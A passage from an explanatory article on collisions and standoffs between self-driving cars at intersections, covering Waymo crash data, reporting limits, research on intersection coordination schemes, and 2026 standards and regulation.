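| Phoenix, July 2025 | Two Waymos collided while leaving neighbouring parking spaces | Yes |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Two Waymos touched during a multi-point turn | Probably |
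| Phoenix, November 2026 | A truck pushed one Waymo into another | No |

The July 2025 crash in Phoenix is the closest match. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11424* reproduces Waymo's description to NHTSA. One Waymo reversed out of its space in a car park and stopped, ready to drive forward and to the left. While it was stopped, a second Waymo began reversing out of the next space on the left. The first car then drove forward, and its front left corner hit the right side of the second. Both cars were driving themselves. The reported speed was 5 mph, nobody reported an injury, and both cars were towed.

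Each car's decision could have looked reasonable given its own forecast. The first car was standing still when the second began to reverse, and a constant-speed forecast would have predicted that it would stay there. The first car's decision is harder to explain, because the second car was already moving when the first set off. The first car may have expected the second to stop, misjudged its path or failed to detect it in time. Only the first explanation would fit mutual anticipation, and Waymo's description does not include either car's predictions.

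A simple count of intersection crashes between automated cars could mislead, because it would include crashes like the one on 16 November 2026, which no forecast or priority rule in either car could have caused. Two Waymos collided at an intersection that day, and three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Waymo says that one of its cars was standing at a traffic light when a truck travelling at more than 80 mph, on a road with a 35 mph limit, hit it and forced it into the next lane, where it struck the second Waymo. Surveillance video from a nearby business showed a fast-moving truck hitting stopped cars, and the police said that speed may have contributed.

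A reader could also easily make the opposite mistake and miss a collision between two self-driving cars if the report didn't identify the other vehicle as a robotaxi. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8278* describes a July 2024 crash in San Francisco in which a Waymo stopped at a four-way stop, waited for its turn, began to turn left and collided with an oncoming vehicle. The report describes that vehicle only as "a passenger car". Its driver was most likely human, but the same words could describe another company's robotaxi.

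### How safe the cars have been at intersections

The crash statistics are a better guide to how these cars cope with human drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, all reported by Waymo for its driverless cars between August 2025 and March 2026. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
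| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

*Serious Waymo crashes, from Understanding AI.*

Only six of the 78 crashes clearly involved crossing paths. In three, a car or bicycle hit the side of a Waymo at an intersection, and in the other three, a car turned left across a Waymo's path. Such crashes happened about once every 17 million miles. The reviewers concluded that human drivers' mistakes caused most of the 78 crashes, and that Waymo's mistakes nearly always came from too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

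In six other crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle. Drivers are responsible for keeping a safe distance, so the Waymos were probably not at fault. But the crashes suggest that yielding is risky when the driver behind doesn't expect it. If two robotaxis braked for each other at an intersection, each would risk being hit from behind.

A federal analysis of both minor and serious crashes found a similar pattern. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) classified 1,437 crashes of light automated vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. About 9% of them, or roughly 130, involved crossing or turning paths. Rear-end crashes made up 31%, and in 97% of those the automated car was the one in front. In about 60% of the crashes that occurred with the automated system engaged, the automated car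 was standing still.

Waymo's own figures to the end of 2025 show that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 83% fewer in which airbags deployed. Its newest figures, for Los Angeles, show no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the company's estimate that human drivers would have had 11 serious injury crashes over that distance. If the estimate is right, luck can't plausibly explain the difference, because a fleet with a true average of 11 would have none only about once in 60,000 times.

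Those Los Angeles figures combine every kind of crash, but an earlier study by Waymo's researchers reported intersection crashes separately. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers had.

Independent researchers have also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76%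 lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at UC Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are probably safer in most conditions, but only in the places where companies let them operate. Sceptics warn that companies have an incentive to leave out or misclassify incidents. IIHS found that companies also have a reason to report crashes, because ignoring the federal rule is a business risk, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported.

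Much of the drop in Waymo's crash rate could come from a change in reporting rules. The Los Angeles Times reports that the rate fell from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, and many minor scrapes no longer count. IIHS judged that only 22% of the earlier crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Applying that share to the 2023 rate would cut it from 57 to about 13.

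### Why the records contain so few encounters

The IIHS study allows a rough estimate of how rarely one driverless Waymo met another. From 2021 to 2024, driverless Waymos covered about 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same places covered about 222 billion. At that ratio, if all the cars had been spread evenly, about 1 in 4,400 of the vehicles that a Waymo met would have been another Waymo.

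IIHS counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymos that were serious enough to report to the police. Even if all of them involved another vehicle, the expected number between two Waymos would be:

64 ÷ 4,400 ≈ 0.015

Even if a meeting between two Waymos were 20 times as dangerous as one between a Waymo and a human driver, the expected number of crashes between them would be only about 0.3, and the most likely number would be zero. An absence of such crashes in those years is therefore weak evidence that the meetings were safe.

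Robotaxis cluster in busy districts and near their depots, so the true number of meetings was higher than this estimate. It is also rising quickly. Doubling a fleet within the same area roughly quadruples the number of meetings, because twice as many cars each meet twice as many others. Meetings between cars from different companies are probably still uncommon. In Austin, Waymo has about 250 cars across 140 square miles, or fewer than two per square mile, and Tesla's Cybercab opened to the public there only in September 2026.

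Many meetings between self-driving cars happen at traffic lights, which set the order of crossing so that the cars' planners don't have to. The San Francisco power cut turned off the lights across a large area and was the closest yet to a large test of crossing without them. Waymo mentioned no collisions between its cars in its account of that day, but it didn't report how often two of them reached a dark signal together. Cars also approach a four-way stop slowly and halt there, which makes a standoff more likely than a crash.

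Standoffs rarely appear in crash records, because neither the federal crash-reporting rule nor California's collision rule requires a company to report two cars that wait for each other without any contact. The Miami Beach encounter became public because someone filmed it. Safety layers that stop both cars in time make the records less complete, since they turn possible collisions into events that crash reports leave out. Videos can't show how often standoffs happen, because people share encounters that look funny or alarming and rarely post clips of two robotaxis taking turns smoothly.

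Even a light touch between two automated cars should usually produce a report, despite the 2025 threshold. According to Waymo's release notes, a company must now report a crash if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, it must still report if only one vehicle was involved or if its own car struck something. When two automated cars collide, at least one has usually struck the other. By contrast, a light touch between a Waymo and a human-driven car goes unreported if the human-driven car struck the Waymo.

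Crashes between two self-driving cars are hard to identify in the federal crash reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) warns that the data may be incomplete or unverified, that some details are redacted and that one crash can have several reports. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, for example, both reported every Cruise crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS study, reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before analysis. An analyst who assumed that two reports of one crash meant two automated cars were involved would misclassify hundreds of crashes.

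Since 2023, the federal form has also included a field for other companies that should be reporting the same crash. Analysts could use it to find collisions between rival fleets, as long as they filter out owners and contractors. But the June 2025 changes removed the address and zip code fields, which makes it harder to match reports or check whether a crash happened at an intersection.

Researchers' filters can also remove relevant cases. Teoh and colleagues excluded 88 incidents that did not happen on public roads, because police records usually omit such incidents and including them would have made the comparison with human drivers unfair. The same filter would exclude the collision between two Waymos in the Phoenix car park. The researchers also read and classified every description by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

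Companies other than Waymo do not have to publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for Zoox or Tesla, let alone a rate for encounters between them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports NHTSA's proposal to extend the reporting order by three years. More years of reports would increase the chance of finding a collision at an intersection. To establish whether each car had predicted that the other would yield, investigators would also need the forecasts both cars logged in the seconds before impact, but the federal form does not include them.

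## Tests of ways to coordinate cars at a crossing

Two cars that predict each other's movements can both be wrong about which will go first. Coordination schemes give them another way to settle the order. Traffic lights and right-of-way rules already do this on most roads, and researchers have tested schemes in which cars book a crossing time by radio, request permission from one another or broadcast their planned paths.

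### Signals, signs and ties

A traffic light works as a correlated equilibrium, because a car that sees green can infer that the crossing traffic sees red. The light also delays cars. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) simulated a light that gave each of four approaches 10 seconds of green and 3 seconds of yellow in turn. A full cycle takes 52 seconds, so a car that enters only on green and arrives at a random moment waits an average of 42² ÷ (2 × 52) ≈ 17 seconds, even with no other traffic. The simulated cars lost about 18 seconds each in light traffic.

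A priority road removes that delay for most cars. The map shows which road's traffic has to yield, so two planners with the same map work out the same order before either car arrives. The rule fails when a driver ignores it, or when the main road is so busy that cars on the side road never find a gap.

At a four-way stop, cars go in order of arrival, and in a tie the car on the right goes first. This tie-break works for two cars on crossing roads. It also works for three cars, because one of them has an empty approach on its right, so it goes first and the others follow in turn. When four cars tie, they all wait, because the rule orders each pair of neighbours but puts no car first among the four. A single exception would fix this, such as letting the car from the north go first, because the other three could then follow the usual rule.

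Cars can also disagree about whether a tie has occurred, even if they use the same threshold. Suppose the threshold is half a second, and car A stops half a second before car B, on its right. If A measures the difference as 0.52 seconds, it concludes that it arrived first. If B measures 0.48 seconds, it concludes that they tied and it has priority. Both then go, but they are starting from a standstill and have time to brake.

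### Booking a time and a path

Cars can avoid such disagreements if one computer decides for all of them. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, designed a reservation system in which a computer at the junction, the intersection manager, divides the junction into a grid of tiles and handles requests in the order they arrive:

1. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time and speed, the direction it will take, its size and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
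2. The manager simulates the car's path across the grid and notes which tiles the car would need at each moment, including a safety buffer.
3. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moments, the manager refuses. Before refusing, it tries the path both with the car accelerating through the junction and, unless the car would arrive very slowly, at a constant speed.
4. If the path is free, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that tells the car how to accelerate as it crosses.
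5. A car without a confirmation may not enter, so it slows down and asks again. A car that can't keep its reservation cancels it.

With this system, the two identical cars 60 m from the crossing would not need to forecast each other's behavior. If both requested the same time, the manager would grant the request it processed first and refuse the other. The choice could be arbitrary, depending on which message arrived a millisecond sooner, but the same decision would apply to both cars.

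Early versions could still block the junction because cars had to keep a constant speed while crossing. A car that had slowed down to wait would cross slowly and hold its tiles for longer, which made the next car slow down even more, until traffic stopped. Letting cars accelerate inside the junction solved this.

Another fault left the car at the front of a queue stuck. The cars behind it predicted that they would soon speed up, so they reserved the tiles it needed, even though they couldn't reach the junction until it moved. Each request was reasonable given that car's own forecast. Dresner and Stone changed the manager so that, after refusing a car, it also refuses requests from cars that seem to be further back in the same lane.

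The finished system caused very little delay in simulation. With three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 25 m/s, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. A computerised stop sign delayed cars by about 3 seconds compared with an unobstructed crossing, even in light traffic. In an earlier test with one lane each way and about one car per second, the reservation system added less than a tenth of a second, while traffic lights with several different cycle lengths could not clear cars as fast as they arrived.

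Those lights ran on fixed cycles, so a modern signal that responds to traffic would have performed better. The simulated cars also never skidded, and no pedestrians crossed the road. The size of the manager's advantage is therefore uncertain, but it would probably still have one, since a light holds back whole streams of traffic and the manager only has to keep individual cars apart.

First come, first served can let fewer cars through than grouping cars by road. Suppose a car can follow another from the same road after 1 second but must wait 3 seconds after a car from the other road. If the roads alternate car by car, the junction handles 1,200 cars an hour. If they alternate in groups of five, each group takes 7 seconds and the junction handles about 2,570 cars an hour.

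In *Polling-systems-based Autonomous Vehicle Coordination in Traffic Intersections with No Traffic Signals* (2016), Miculescu and Karaman designed a central controller that forms such groups. They proved that the cars never collide if the controlled stretch of road before the junction is long enough, and that delays stay within a known limit. The required length depends on the cars' top speed and acceleration. For example, a car travelling at 13 m/s that brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² needs about 85 m to stop and get back up to speed.

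The controller can use different rules for when to switch roads. If it serves one road until the queue is empty, a steady stream of cars could keep the other road waiting for a long time. Switching after a fixed number of cars prevents this. But the proof applies only if the controller commands every car on both approaches.

### When a car breaks down in the junction

The reservation system saves time by letting cars pass very close to one another, which makes a breakdown dangerous. *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, a companion paper by Dresner and Stone (2008), explains that cars normally have to ignore other vehicles their sensors detect in the junction. An ordinary safety layer would treat a planned near miss as an imminent collision, and if the car braked, it would miss its reservation and obstruct the cars behind it.

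To test the effects of a breakdown, the researchers made one simulated car stop suddenly in a busy junction. Any car that touched a crashed car also stopped. The researchers counted crashed cars for the next 60 seconds.

| Safeguards | 3 lanes each way | 6 lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Manager stops granting reservations | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Manager also sends a warning, which 60% of cars receive | 1.9 | 2.7 |
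| Manager also sends a warning, which all cars receive | 1.4 | 1.8 |

*Average number of crashed cars, including the one that the researchers stopped, from Dresner and Stone.*

Most of the improvement comes from refusing new reservations, because cars without one stay out of the junction. The warning helps cars that already have a reservation. Those that can still stop before the junction do so, and those already inside start using their sensors again. The researchers first considered making every warned car brake at once, but that would have trapped cars that could have driven clear.

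These results assume that the manager detects the crash immediately. With a five-second delay, about as many cars crashed as when the manager reacted immediately but no car received its warning.

In tests where 5% of drivers were human, fewer cars crashed even without safeguards (19.3 with three lanes and 49.3 with six). Dresner and Stone attribute this to the wider margins the system leaves for human drivers and to those drivers' caution. Those tests also had only a third as much traffic, which probably explains part of the difference.

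Dresner and Stone argue that the system could still make travel safer overall. If accidents today involved only one car each, and accidents under their system involved 3.2, cutting the number of accidents by about 70% would keep the total number of cars involved the same. They consider this achievable because driver error causes most crashes. But they count damaged cars rather than injuries, and they leave out new causes of accidents, such as a software fault in the manager.

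Cars could keep their safety layers switched on if engineers scheduled wider gaps between vehicles. By default, Autoware's checker triggers when two arrival times stay less than a second apart, so the gaps would have to be longer than that, and fewer cars would get through.

### Claims without a manager

A manager costs too much for most small junctions, so VanMiddlesworth and colleagues designed a system that needs only radios in the cars. Within 75 m of the junction, each car repeatedly broadcasts a claim that gives its lane, its direction, whether it has stopped, and when it will enter and leave. A car may enter only after broadcasting its claim for at least 0.4 seconds, and only if no other car's claim outranks it.

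All the cars rank claims by the same rules. A stopped car outranks a moving one. When two moving cars' claims conflict, the car that will leave the junction sooner goes first. If both have stopped, the one on the right goes first. If the order is still unsettled, a car going straight goes before one that is turning, and finally the car with the lower identification number goes first.

In the two-car example, each car might claim that it will leave the junction after 4.99 seconds. Neither has stopped or is turning, so the car with the lower identification number goes first, and the other claims a later time. The cars no longer depend on their own measurements of which is closer. An error in a claim may change which car goes first, but if both cars receive both claims, they agree on the order.

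In simulations by VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, their system caused almost no delay with fewer than 0.2 cars per second, compared with about 3 seconds at a four-way stop. Their system could handle up to about 0.4 cars per second, and the stop sign about 0.35. Above those levels, a traffic light worked better.

Under the published ranking, four stopped cars could still block one another if they all want to go straight on. If "on the right" has its usual meaning, each car's claim loses to that of the car on its right, and the identification numbers are never used because the earlier rule has already ranked each pair. Small differences in timing would normally help, since the first car to move its claim to a later time lets another go. If all four kept changing their claims at the same moment, they could stay stuck.

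Lost messages are more dangerous here than in the reservation system, where a car that receives no message from the manager stays out of the junction. Without a manager, a car that receives no messages may treat the junction as free. The researchers ran thousands of half-hour simulations in which cars lost varying shares of the messages. The system behaved normally when cars lost up to 30%. With losses of 40–60%, 5 of 1,200 runs ended in a collision, and at 70%, 7 of 200 did.

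This is good evidence that the system tolerates occasional losses, but not that it would be safe on a street. The runs with losses of up to 30% included about 860,000 cars. Even with no collisions among them, the true collision rate could be as high as one per 290,000 cars, whereas engineers usually count crashes at real junctions per million vehicles.

Real losses also tend to come in clusters. If a car sends ten claims a second for 5 seconds and each has an independent 30% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all 50 is negligible. But a faulty radio or a building that blocks the signal could stop all of them.

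### Asking the other cars for permission

A car can also wait for explicit permission, so that silence means "no". Ekenstedt (2019) developed such a protocol at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*. Traffic rules set the initial priorities. Before turning left across oncoming traffic, a car uses an online service to get a list of all the cars with equal or higher priority whose paths could conflict with its own. It then sends each of them a request.

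Each of those cars predicts when it will be in the junction and when the requesting car will be. It grants the request if the two periods don't overlap and it has not already given permission to another car. The requesting car may enter only when every car on the list has agreed. If any car refuses, the requesting car gives up the permissions it has collected and tries again later. After leaving the junction, it sends a release message, and the other cars regain their normal priority.

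An earlier version used a timer instead of a release message. A report under the same title by Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019) explains that if a car stopped unexpectedly in the junction, its permission could expire while it was still there, and another car could then get permission to enter. The researchers therefore made permission last until the car has left. If the release message gets lost, the other cars can work out from the car's position that it has gone.

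Ekenstedt's proof covers safety and progress when messages arrive on time. During long radio failures, it covers only safety, since a car that receives no answers may wait indefinitely. The proof assumes that the list is complete and up to date, that all cars share a clock, and that everyone follows the traffic rules. It also assumes that crossing is safe once every car on the list has checked its prediction and agreed. It therefore shows that the cars reach a consistent agreement, but not that their predictions are right.

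Ekenstedt then simulated one car turning left across the path of another. The tests compared the protocol with a risk estimator, which monitors the other car and brakes when a collision seems likely. They covered 29 starting positions under 13 conditions, including noisy measurements, lost messages and a driver who ignored priority.

| System | Cases with a collision | Cases with a dangerous situation |
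|---|---|---|
| Risk estimator alone | 47 | 106 |
| Negotiation alone | 1 | 13 |
| Both together | 3 | 4 |

*Totals out of 377 cases, calculated from Ekenstedt's results. A situation was dangerous if the fronts of the cars came within 4 m of each other.*

Negotiation prevented nearly all the collisions that the risk estimator allowed. According to the thesis's summary, the combined system had fewer collisions than either part alone, but in these totals it had three and negotiation alone had one. The difference is too small to mean much, and two of the three happened when a driver ignored priority. The clearer benefit of combining them is that dangerous situations fell from 13 to 4.

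The simulated cars also drove much as the protocol predicted, which real drivers may not do. Ekenstedt recommends further tests with recorded human driving and more than two cars.

More cars could cause standoffs. If two cars both need permission from the same two others, each might get one permission and one refusal, give up, and ask again at the same moment. Ekenstedt suggests that the car with the newer request should wait long enough for the older request to succeed. A busy main road is a harder problem because its cars grant permission only when they predict that they won't have to slow down. Cars on the side road could then wait as long as they would at a yield sign, so Ekenstedt also suggests changing the default priorities from time to time.

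### Broadcasting a planned path

Cars could share their plans without a procedure for reaching agreement. *A Subsumption Scheme for Emergent Collaboration of Self-Driving Vehicles in Intersections* (Cherubini, Rosati Papini and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each car broadcasts its intended path for the next few seconds. The other cars use that path instead of their own forecast, then choose their own plans as usual.

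Cherubini and colleagues, most of them at the University of Trento in Italy, simulated two cars approaching a junction at 50 km/h from about 350 m away. They varied one car's starting point in 61 steps, each equivalent to a tenth of a second of travel. When the starting points were far enough apart, both cars kept a constant speed. In nearly all the other cases, one car slowed slightly to leave a gap of about 1.5 seconds. The researchers note that people would want a longer gap, since human drivers usually leave 3 to 4 seconds.

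In an exact tie, both cars found the junction busy and began to brake. One went first only because small errors in speed control made the cars deviate slightly from their plans. Each car had accurate information about the other's plan, but this did not determine which car should change its own, so they reacted to each other much as two adaptive planners would. The researchers suggest that a difference of about 0.1 seconds in how far ahead the cars reserve the junction could break the tie.

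Adding a third car just behind one of the others changed the order in which the cars crossed in some cases. The car with a close follower tended to avoid braking, so the car on the other road sometimes let both pass. Near the point where the order changed, the system occasionally switched between two almost equally good outcomes.

### What messages can't settle

Radio messages give cars information that their sensors may lack. A car can reach another that is hidden behind a parked lorry, and it can announce a turn before it begins to slow. Messages might also have helped in Austin, where, according to World Journal, a Zoox appeared to reverse to make room while a Waymo kept advancing.

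But a sender can't assume that its message arrived. If it asks for a confirmation, the other car can't tell whether the confirmation arrived either. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, in which no number of messages over an unreliable channel can make both sides certain that they agree. In the reservation system, the manager keeps the tiles reserved as if its confirmation had arrived, and the car stays out of the intersection until it receives one, so a lost confirmation wastes time but doesn't cause a collision.

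Cars could also gain priority by sending misleading messages. Digital signatures prove who sent a message, but not that it is true. In the system by VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, a moving car could claim to have stopped to get priority over other moving cars. The researchers suggest random checks, like those police use to catch speeding drivers. Dresner and Stone's system gives priority to ambulances, so it would need a way to stop ordinary cars from identifying themselves as ambulances. In the Trento system, a car could get priority by reserving the junction further ahead than it needed to.

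Pedestrians, cyclists and most human drivers will not send messages, so Dresner and Stone keep the traffic lights. Human drivers cross on green, and pedestrians and cyclists could use a push-button signal. An automated car can also cross on red if the manager finds a path that avoids every tile the green light has opened to human drivers.

### Who has to take part

When half the simulated drivers were human, automated cars had slightly shorter delays than human drivers under this mixed system, and nobody waited longer than at an ordinary traffic light. Large reductions in delay came only when fewer than about 10% of drivers were human, because the light could then turn green for one lane at a time and leave most of the junction free for reservations. However, when human drivers made up 5% of traffic, they waited much longer than the automated cars and, when traffic was sparse, longer than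 they would have at an ordinary light.

Systems that coordinate cars directly with each other require both cars to have a compatible radio. If 10% of cars have one and cars meet at random, only 1% of meetings are between two equipped cars. If 50% have one, 25% of meetings are.

| Scheme | What settles the order | Who must adopt it | If only some cars take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | The signal | Road authority | Works for everyone who obeys it |
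| Priority rule | Road, position or arrival time | Lawmakers and all drivers | Works only if others follow the same rule |
| Reservation system | Intersection manager | Road authority and carmakers | Others need a light, and the savings shrink |
| Broadcast claims | Shared ranking | Carmakers | Others would have to yield to every approaching car |
| Negotiation | Permission from cars with priority | Carmakers and an online service | A car missing from the list could arrive unannounced |
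| Shared paths | Each planner's response | Carmakers | Cars must forecast the others themselves |

A robotaxi company could begin with its own fleet, since it controls the software in every car. Those fleets are growing quickly. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 automated vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 in six months. But a private system would help only when two cars from the same fleet met, and if rival companies each built their own, their messages might be incompatible.

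### Standards and rules in late 2026

SAE International, which publishes technical standards for vehicles, distinguishes four kinds of cooperation: sharing a car's status, sharing its intentions, seeking agreement and following instructions. Cars share intentions in the Trento system, seek agreement under the Chalmers protocol and follow instructions from a reservation manager. In 2023, SAE published J3186, a standard for messages that let vehicles share and coordinate manoeuvres.

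A standard makes messages readable but doesn't require any car to send them. In 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring new cars to broadcast their position and speed, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Even that rule would have covered only a car's status, which two planners could still interpret differently.

It is unclear whether any robotaxi company's cars share their plans with a rival's cars. Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes clips that Tesla released in October 2026. In one, a Tesla robotaxi stops in its lane as a Waymo turning right swings partly into its path. In another, a Tesla brakes for a car from Avride, another robotaxi company, that joins from the right. Infobae doesn't mention any messages between the cars, and a car that relied only on its sensors could have done the same. Tesla chose the clips to promote its safety record, so they are weak evidence of how such encounters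 usually go.

A United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and must keep monitoring their vehicles after approval.

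These news reports don't mention any requirement to test one company's automated cars against another's, although the full regulation might include one. Comparing each car with a competent human wouldn't replace such a test, because two cars could both pass in ordinary traffic and still disagree about which should go first when they reach a crossing at the same time. Similarly, two designs can each pass a test with the same reference car and be unsafe together. The rules do require cars to record safety-relevant data, which would help investigators most if it included each car's prediction of what the other would do.

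WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027. The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, which may explain the difference. The first treaty allows cars approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, which doesn't allow this.

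In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. States can add their own requirements. According to KEDT, Texas passed rules in 2026 that require companies to register with the state, prepare emergency plans with local police and take part in a public engagement portal. None of these measures tests how two companies' cars behave when they meet.

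China's standards may be more detailed than the UN rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the government is preparing mandatory national standards that build on the UN rules. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft was complete by June and awaiting approval, and that it includes standardised test scenarios. Neither report describes the other vehicles in those scenarios, which could be scripted or run another company's planner.
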